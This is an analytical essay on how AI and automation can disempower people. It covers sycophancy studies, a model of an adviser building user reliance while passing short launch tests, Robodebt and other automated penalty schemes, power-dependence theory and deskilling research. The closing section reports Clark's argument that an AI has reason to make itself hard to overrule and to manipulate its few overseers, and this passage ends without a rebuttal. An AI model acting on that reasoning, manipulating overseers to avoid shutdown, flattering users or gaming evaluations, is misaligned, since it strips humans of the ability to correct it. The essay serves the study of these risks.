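A feed rewards people with the attention of others, while a chatbot can supply approval itself. In an example from The Decoder, someone asks whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy.

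Sycophancy could strengthen itself through a loop:

1. A person describes a quarrel, and the chatbot tells them they were right.
2. They enjoy the answer, so they give it a thumbs-up or come back with the next quarrel.
3. The company uses ratings like this to train a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would favour.
4. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the preference model.
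5. The new version agrees more readily, and people consult it about more things, which produces more ratings.

The user and the chatbot shape each other's behaviour, as the pairs in Kelley and Thibaut's experiments did, and the user can become dependent without anyone planning it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on the early steps. The researchers gave 11 models a total of 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers chose 2,000 of the items from Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer on 51 per cent of these posts. The models tested are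 no longer current.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how agreement affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of an agreeing reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined dispute (two experiments) | Real conflict |
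|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and were about 13 per cent more willing to consult the same source again. A friendly, human-sounding style mattered much less than agreement, and didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

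The study had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers tended to take it as agreement. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured only people's stated willingness to return after a single exchange, which falls short of the "dependence" in the title because someone can prefer a flattering adviser and still rarely consult it.

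### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in actual use by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation if that person's beliefs about it are false, if their value judgements aren't really their own, or if their actions go against their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the risk of disempowerment. A chatbot might create this risk by, for example, confirming a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking them, telling a user that their partner is a narcissist, or writing every message in a courtship,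 with emojis and instructions to wait three to four hours before sending.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

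The chatbot rarely invented false claims outright. Usually people came with a suspicion, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on the confirmation. In 0.048 per cent of conversations there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

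The classifier adds uncertainty. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so it could reach that figure even if it often rated mild cases as moderate.

To learn what users liked, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This is how the share of thumbs-ups compared with the average:

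| What was distorted | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People rated the chatbot lower when they regretted what they had done, but most of those who adopted a false belief still believed it, so they had no reason to complain. A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore encourage harms that people don't notice, such as false beliefs, while discouraging the ones they do.

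Companies don't train on raw ratings alone, however, and the training step in this loop looks weaker than the steps before and after it. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select one. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies chosen at random, so the preference model neither worsened the problem nor corrected it. Risky conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had grown more willing to confide in Claude.

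### Advice that people stop checking

Sharma and colleagues studied individual conversations. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) mathematically models what could happen over a long relationship with an AI that can only talk and that the person is always free to ignore. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't find the way by herself. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

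The central variable is ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 she ignores it, and at ε = 1 she always does as it says. After each round, ε becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message increases it. The factor 1 − ε is the share of her behaviour that the advice doesn't yet govern, so her reliance grows more slowly as it increases.

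In each round the adviser gives either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that does. The less useful answer immediately lowers approval by c. But a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher, which adds αε to approval in every round. The adviser's patience, γ, is how much approval in the next round counts compared with approval now.

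Take α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.1, no fading, and γ = 0.55. The first reliance-building message costs 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the approval in every later round. Those gains are worth

0.1 × (0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + …) ≈ 0.122,

so the message pays. The next one raises ε by only 0.09, worth 0.110, and still pays. Another would add 0.081, worth 0.099, which is just less than it costs. The adviser therefore stops with ε at 0.19. More patient advisers go much further:

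| Patience (γ) | Rounds spent building reliance | Final share of behaviour that follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.89 |

A test at launch misses this for two reasons. First, a new user's ε is near zero, so no single message can change much of what she does. The tester correctly finds that every message is harmless, but the messages then raise ε. Second, the test may be too short. In another of Oberman's examples, reliance grows ten times more slowly (η = 0.01) and γ is 0.95. In a session of 15 rounds, the system would give up 0.1 in reward to build reliance and regain at most 0.097, so its best strategy is to answer helpfully throughout. In a session of 16 rounds, it would regain 0.102, so the same system with the same goal would pass the shorter test and start building reliance in slightly longer use.

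Oberman counts control as lost even if the adviser is kind. An adviser that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway does her no harm, but if ε is 0.89, it could redirect 89 per cent of her behaviour by changing its recommendations. This resembles the fate control held by an administration that pays everyone an unconditional income but could later attach conditions.

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold. One is that reliance raises approval. Another is that there is only one adviser, so the user can't compare answers or switch. She also either obeys or does what she would have done anyway, and never uses the advice to make a better plan of her own. Probably the least realistic assumption is that her reliance doesn't depend on whether the advice was any good. If she catches enough mistakes to lose 30 per cent of her reliance each round (δ = 0.3), then at γ = 0.55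 the first reliance-building message is worth only about 0.089. This is less than its cost, so the adviser never sends one. But she has to check the advice to catch mistakes, and she checks less as ε rises, so this protection weakens as she needs it more.

Another assumption may make Oberman's model too optimistic. It assumes that a message that builds reliance lowers approval at first, so only a patient adviser would send it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people immediately rated flattering replies higher and were also more willing to come back. If flattery builds reliance, then c, the initial loss of approval, is negative, and even a system trained on one reply at a time would learn to flatter. Keeping sessions short would not remove that incentive.

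### The case for relying on advice

Relying on an adviser is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their own values. They also don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Most patients, for example, are better off for deferring to their doctors.

Oberman's simplest example can't show this benefit, because the person in it always makes the best choice on her own. Suppose instead that she chooses well 70 per cent of the time on her own and that her adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. If she follows the adviser in half of her decisions, she chooses well in 80 per cent of them, but the most she can guarantee if it turns against her falls from 70 to 35 per cent. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on how likely the adviser is to turn and how long she would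 keep following bad advice. Oberman's guarantee is based on the assumption that she never stops, but a driver whose app kept sending her into dead ends would probably stop relying on it.

People do pull back from systems that serve them badly. Facebook made its 2018 change partly because users were already commenting and sharing less, and within months many told the company that their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed found other sources of traffic. Chatbots can also influence people for the better. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

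People can protect themselves from bad advice much better if they find out it was bad. A driver who gets wrong directions finds out within minutes. But if a chatbot persuades someone that their sister was entirely to blame for a quarrel, they may stop calling her and never hear anything that would change their mind.

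## Automated penalties and benefits in government

Someone who gets a wrong demand from a government usually can't switch to another one, the way a driver can switch apps after getting bad directions. The same government may also pay their benefits, hold their tax refund and have the power to take money from their bank account. Governments began automating penalties long before current AI, mostly with simple programs, so there is a good record of what went wrong and how people found out.

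An automated penalty typically has five steps:

1. A program compares two sets of records, such as the income a person reported to the benefits office and the income their employer reported to the tax office.
2. It flags differences.
3. The agency presumes that the person was at fault unless they prove otherwise.
4. It demands money or stops a payment.
5. The person can appeal, but they have to start the appeal themselves.

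The third step causes most of the harm. A difference between two records is a good reason to look into a case, and an official who does so may find an innocent explanation. If nobody looks, people who don't reply are treated as guilty, though they may have failed to reply for many other reasons, such as having moved house.

### How Robodebt worked

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The program divided that total evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

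Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. If her employer gave the whole year as the period she worked, the program would count $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits.

Deanna Amato worked in a cafe and became a full-time student in February 2012. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed after she took the government to court, sets out how the department calculated her debt. She had earned $24,811 in a tax year of 366 days, so her average fortnightly income was

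$24,811 ÷ 366 × 14 ≈ $949.05.

The department used this figure in place of the income she had reported in each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012. It decided that she owed $2,924.28 and added a penalty of $291.10. Even without the penalty, this was more than the $2,882.20 it had paid her for those weeks, because it had also counted a fortnight before her payments began.

| Date | What the department did | Debt before penalty |
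|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Averaged her annual income | $2,924.28 |
| March 2019 | Rechecked the dates after she phoned | $2,504.42 |
| August 2019 | Used records from her employer and bank | $1.48 |

The final review also found that the department had underpaid her by $486.64 in other fortnights, so on balance it had owed her money. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the department did not use its power to demand records from her employer and bank until she sued, and both replied within two weeks.

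### The official who handled the case

Humans were involved in some Robodebt cases, including Amato's. Compliance officers ran the calculation at 8.21 one morning in February 2018 and phoned her three minutes later, then again at 10.49 the next day. She didn't answer either call, and at 11.42 an officer decided that she owed the money.

The department's manual required officers to check her file and make two genuine attempts to reach her. If those failed, they had to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to establish a debt. They couldn't rely on the income she had reported in 2012 unless they spoke to her and verified it. An officer might well have suspected that a student's earnings were uneven, but the manual gave them no way to act on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officer had formal authority, but the formula and the manual had already determined the outcome.

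Amato didn't know about the debt because the department was writing to an address she had left in 2014. She had no duty to update it because she was no longer on benefits. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 through an automatic exchange between two of its computer systems. She updated her address ten days later, but the department didn't resend its letters. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019.

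The scheme's designers had meant to involve even fewer staff. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, later compared Robodebt with the older process in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and asked employers for details where necessary. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and its predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most of them. Designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone. Some letters asked about income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

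Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and also notes many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### A simple program

The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Its central calculation was a division anyone could do by hand. The harm came from applying that division to hundreds of thousands of people and leaving almost nobody free to depart from the result.

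Officials can also calculate debts unlawfully for decades without a scheme like Robodebt. According to the University of Sydney's *the ghost of robodebt* (2025), the government used income apportionment, a related unlawful method, to calculate more than 5.3 million debts from the early 1990s to 2020.

Modern AI could have done better in some ways, such as by noticing that Amato was a student and asking her employer for fortnightly figures at almost no cost. Whether an agency would use AI this way depends on what the agency is trying to achieve. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. In tests by Ling and colleagues, wage-setting agents with a savings target started breaking the law when they could no longer meet it legally.

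### What stopped it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing that proposal.

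The Canberra Times reported that a front-line worker wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, telling her that she was being misled about how staff calculated debts. By the end of May, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement with victims, criticised the government for neither following these decisions nor appealing them. Each decision helped only the person who had brought the case. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the government was sending 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

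The Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government, also looked into the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled that investigation.

Amato sued in June 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November and conceded Amato's case before a full hearing. It later promised to refund everyone whose money it had taken on that basis, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay a further $112 million. The court approved the settlement in June 2021.

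At that point Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. After a change of government in 2022, the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to $548.5 million. Before that settlement, the Royal Commission had put the scheme's net cost to the government at $565 million.

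### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. From 2013, it used a model that learned from earlier cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a case.

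The rule officials then applied was also much harsher than Australia's. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the unproven amount was small. Fixing the risk model would not have been enough, because the rule could still ruin a family over a real but trivial mistake.

Dutch courts were also slower to help than Australian tribunals, which had repeatedly rejected averaging. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents, their lawyers, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. As in Australia, someone inside the government had objected. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate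 them, but her superiors didn't act on her advice.

### China's social credit system

Researchers such as Vincent Brussee, who studied China's social credit system at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, describe it as a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local experiments. Much of it concerns companies, and much of it depends on officials entering records by hand. Popular accounts describe a far more advanced system in which an AI gives every citizen a single score that changes with their behaviour, but China has no such national score.

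The best-known punishment in China's social credit system enforces court judgments. If someone is able to obey a judgment and refuses, a court can put them on a public blacklist, and ticketing systems then block them from buying flights or seats on high-speed trains. Software carries out the punishment, but people set the criterion and a court decides the case. This arrangement can still cause harm. In 2017, the journalist Liu Hu found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case.

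The personal scores in China's social credit system are mostly local. The city of Rongcheng started residents on 1,000 points, adding points for activities such as volunteering and deducting them for offences. In 2019 a senior official at the national planning agency said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Sesame Credit, which many foreign reports confused with the state system, is a private company's scoring service.

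### What governments do with current AI

Governments mostly say they use newer AI to flag or review cases, with a person making the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff then decide the flagged cases, so an innocent person may wait longer for money even if staff eventually approve the request. The department's own analysis in 2024 found that the model disproportionately flagged people of some ages and nationalities.

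In June 2025 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, announced a six-year trial in six states, to start in January 2026. Private companies would use AI to help review whether certain treatments qualified for payment. Clinicians would make any decision to refuse payment, but the companies would receive a share of the money saved by avoiding unnecessary treatment. The agency said it would also judge the quality of the companies' work. Still, the payment rule gives companies a reason to recommend refusals, and the clinicians' real authority will depend on how many cases they have time to examine properly.

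Australia's government has been more cautious about new AI than about older automation. Services Australia, which pays benefits, has explored using machine learning to detect fraud and debt, but this work is a "long, long way" from ready for use, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. It says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff training, but welfare advocates say it hasn't shown that it has fixed the unlawful decisions.

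Comparisons to Robodebt, fair or not, can now stop a scheme early. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Treasurer confirmed a pause on tax office letters about unpaid retirement contributions after media reports likened them to Robodebt.

### Which safeguards needed people inside

Australian government staff failed to stop Robodebt. SBS reports that an inquiry into officials' conduct blamed intimidating senior leaders for a culture in which employees felt they couldn't raise risks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions.

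But the outside checks also depended on people inside the government. The Ombudsman relied on officials to tell the truth, and one of them didn't. Amato's lawsuit put pressure on the government, whose own lawyer then advised that the scheme broke the law. The Royal Commission drew on more than 958,000 documents and the testimony of 115 witnesses. The 2014 legal advice did not help anyone on benefits at the time, but nine years later it helped to prove what officials had known.

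If AI agents had done the department's work, Amato could still have sued, as long as she had a lawyer and the government obeyed the court. The Royal Commission's task might have been harder, even though agents can keep fuller records than people and have no promotion to lose by reporting a problem. With one instruction, a manager could stop every agent from reporting problems before anyone had written down an objection. To keep Robodebt going, senior officials had to ignore or mislead many people, some of whom kept copies.

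## How people and institutions become dependent

Australia could give up Robodebt because officials could go back to asking employers for records. An organisation without an older method to return to may have to keep a system it knows is harmful. People can get into a similar position with an app or an online marketplace.

### Emerson's theory of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson's central claim equates this with dependence:

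power of A over B = dependence of B on A

A party has power over those who depend on it, even if it never uses that power. When two parties depend heavily on each other, each has a lot of power over the other, but neither has the advantage. Jaquette writes in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* that the parties can be groups as well as people, and that Emerson's theory became the basis for a later one about how organisations depend on outside resources.

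Take a seller who earns £50,000 a year from lamps she makes, partly through a marketplace where an AI sets the fees, ranks the products and closes accounts. If she refuses its new terms, she loses her account. Refusing costs her

income through the marketplace × (1 − share she could replace elsewhere).

Emerson said only which way each factor pushes, so multiplying them is a simplification.

| | 20% of income through the marketplace | 80% of income through the marketplace |
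|---|---|---|
| Income at stake | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| Share she could replace | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of refusing | £5,000 | £30,000 |
| Income left if she refuses | £45,000 | £20,000 |

She can replace a smaller share of her marketplace income in the second case because she has let her own website lapse and would have to find buyers for many more lamps. That income is four times as high as in the first case, but refusing costs her six times as much. The marketplace could raise her fees by almost £30,000 a year before she would do better by leaving. It hardly depends on her. If it collects £6,000 a year in fees on her lamps, and 95 per cent of her customers would buy someone else's there instead, her departure costs it £300 a year.

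Emerson identified four changes that make such a relationship more equal:

1. The weaker side wants less of what the stronger side controls. The seller might decide to live on less.
2. The weaker side finds other sources. She could rebuild her website.
3. The stronger side comes to want more from the weaker one. People often achieve this by giving the stronger side status, which costs them little. Software may not care about status, but the marketplace's owner might want a range of lamps that no rival sells.
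4. The stronger side loses its alternatives. If all the lamp makers threatened to leave together, customers could no longer switch to another one.

He distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that obeying hurts less. The seller might come to regard paying for every return as a normal part of business. She would feel better but be just as dependent when the next demand came.

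### How dependence grows

Competition can push an organisation into using a system it would rather avoid. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight of AI to lose out to firms that hand over more decisions. This will only happen if the AI is good or cheap enough for customers to notice and the law lets firms replace people with it. Suppose one insurer's staff settle claims in four days at a cost of £40 each, while a rival's software settles them in a minute for £2. The first insurer has to charge more for a slower service, and its managers may adopt the software even if they think their staff make fairer decisions.

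Alternatives can disappear because other people stop using them, especially if the users share a fixed cost. Say a craft fair costs £20,000 to run and 100 sellers pay £200 each. If 60 move to the marketplace, the other 40 have to pay £500 each. Some of them leave too, and the fair closes. Each seller who moved may have chosen well for herself, but together they made every seller more dependent on the marketplace, including those who never wanted to join it.

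Organisations also rebuild their records and contracts around an AI system. Going back becomes expensive if staff can't read the records without the software, or if the contracts promise something that only the software can do. An insurer that has promised its customers a decision within a minute can't return to human claims handlers without breaking that promise. Some organisations start using AI without ever deciding to. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, found that vendors were adding AI features to software the companies already used, which left the companies no choice about adopting AI.

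People reshape their work to suit whatever evaluates it, as job applicants do when they expect an AI assessor. This makes them more dependent only if the changes are worth less elsewhere. The lamp maker can use her skill anywhere if she learns to take clearer photographs, but if she takes her name off her lamps because the marketplace ranks plain titles higher, customers elsewhere won't know who she is.

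An organisation can also lose the people who would object to an AI system if questioning it counts against them when they apply for a job or a promotion. For example, a reviewer who approves the software's recommendations without checking them might close 60 cases a day, while one who checks them closes 30. If the agency promotes people for closing cases, most of its managers will eventually be people who seldom checked. This can happen without anyone intending to get rid of critics, and the agency could avoid it by also rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch.

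Finally, people lose skills they no longer practise, or never learn them. Researchers have studied this more directly than the other ways dependence grows.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the periods of about three months before and after it arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which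 is also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

The software may not have caused the fall. The two periods involved different patients, and the researchers could adjust for age and sex but not for every difference. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully with or without the software. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could mean those centres had just had an unusually good three months. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

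Even if the software was responsible, doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience probably didn't forget within a few months how to spot a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused without it. That might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A newer trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without polyp-detecting software, then with it, then without it again. This is how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

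| | Before | With the software | After losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers accounted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The margins of error were narrow enough that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. But the Norwegian measure ignores smaller polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians stopped using it completely. So it is still uncertain whether using this kind of software for a few months harms a doctor's skill.

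AI may do more to stop people learning a skill in the first place. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and then a quiz about it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The trial covered only one short task, so it can't show how much the engineers would learn over a year of such work.

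Accountants at a Finnish IT services company lost skills over a much longer period, using software far simpler than current AI. For more than a decade, a program had done most of the accounting for the company's fixed assets, such as equipment. In 2015 the company decided to replace it with a general accounting system, which left staff to do many of the calculations in spreadsheets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that the accountants had to relearn complicated procedures because they had lost some of their expertise, which had been hard to notice while the program was running.

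*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm, explains how dependence on software can reinforce itself. Reliable software makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to what it does, practise less and check its results less carefully. Their skills then decline, so they have to rely on the software more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

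Both studies describe a single organisation and rely heavily on interviews, so they can't show how common the problem is. Losing a skill also doesn't mean automation was a mistake. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left his team unprepared. He may have been right about the software, since a decade of saved work could easily be worth a difficult period of relearning.

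### Staff who supervise software

Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah interviewed people at their workplaces, mostly large, established firms in healthcare, retail, finance or manufacturing. Where these firms used generative AI, staff did fewer tasks themselves and spent more time supervising software. In customer service, for example, some people who used to talk to customers now oversaw customers' conversations with a bot.

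The staff weren't necessarily becoming less skilled. Some tools let beginners do work that used to take experience, while others required as much expertise as before or more. The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required, and no significant layoffs linked to the tools. But the interviewees were often managers, not the people whose jobs had changed, and large old companies tend to change slowly. In software engineering, employers had slowed junior hiring. Armstrong and Shah couldn't tell whether this was because of what AI could already do or what employers expected it to do.

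Expectations alone could make firms more dependent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it. Firms then have fewer skilled people and need the AI sooner.

The firms in the MIT study also became more likely to buy AI tools instead of building their own. Early on, a staffing company built a program to write job descriptions because it wanted the experience, even though it expected to be able to buy a cheaper one soon. As vendors offered more products, most firms had less reason to develop that kind of expertise. A firm that can choose between five vendors doesn't depend much on any one of them, but it may still depend on AI in general, because switching vendors won't bring back the staff who used to do the work.

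People can also lose the skill of supervising. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly may pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

### Why institutions find it harder to go back

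An institution can lose a skill even if none of its staff forget it. Suppose 10 per cent of the people who can do a job by hand leave each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise software that does it. After ten years, 35 per cent of them remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If 20 per cent leave each year, 11 per cent remain. So even if individual doctors keep their skills, as the Norwegian trial suggests, a hospital that trained all its new doctors with AI could run out of people who could work without it.

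A person can often stop using a system more easily than an institution can. A courier who deletes a delivery app loses income, perhaps more than he can afford, but he still knows the city and can use that knowledge in another job. A ministry that switches off its benefits software still has to pay people the following week. To go back to the old method, it would need staff who know the rules, records they can read and experienced people to train newcomers, all at once. The ministry has far more money than the courier and might persuade some retired staff to return, but it can't quickly hire experienced caseworkers if nobody has been training them.

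The minister would still have the legal right to switch the software off. Suppose it decides a million claims a year and a caseworker can decide 500. The ministry keeps all its caseworkers at first, then lets most of them go:

| | Caseworkers | Claims they could decide in a year | Claims left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 800 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Year 10 | 200 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

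Suppose the software starts wrongly refusing 5 per cent of claims, or 50,000 a year. In year 1, the minister can switch it off and let the caseworkers take over. In year 10, switching it off for a year would prevent those 50,000 wrong refusals but leave 900,000 claims undecided. A sensible minister might leave it running while engineers try to fix it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss approves a subordinate's proposal because she doesn't know enough to reject it. This minister knows that the software is making mistakes but can't overrule it without serious consequences, so better information alone would not restore her real authority.

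### Why an AI might make itself hard to overrule

The ministry got into this position without any AI wanting it to. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI could have a reason to seek such a position, even if its goals were benign. An AI that humans might stop before it finishes can expect to achieve

X − vL,

where X is what it would achieve if nobody ever intervened, v is the chance that someone will, and L is how much it would lose on average if they did. If X is 100, v is 10 per cent and L is 60, the AI can expect to achieve 94. If v fell to 2 per cent, it could expect 98.8. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time and that an intervention would set back.

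An AI that aims to improve human welfare has a strong reason not to harm the population. But only a few people, such as operators and regulators, can switch it off, and they sometimes intervene because of legal liability or political pressure, which may have little to do with anyone's welfare. The AI could therefore expect to do more good if they intervened less, and the harm from manipulating a few dozen overseers would barely reduce total human welfare.

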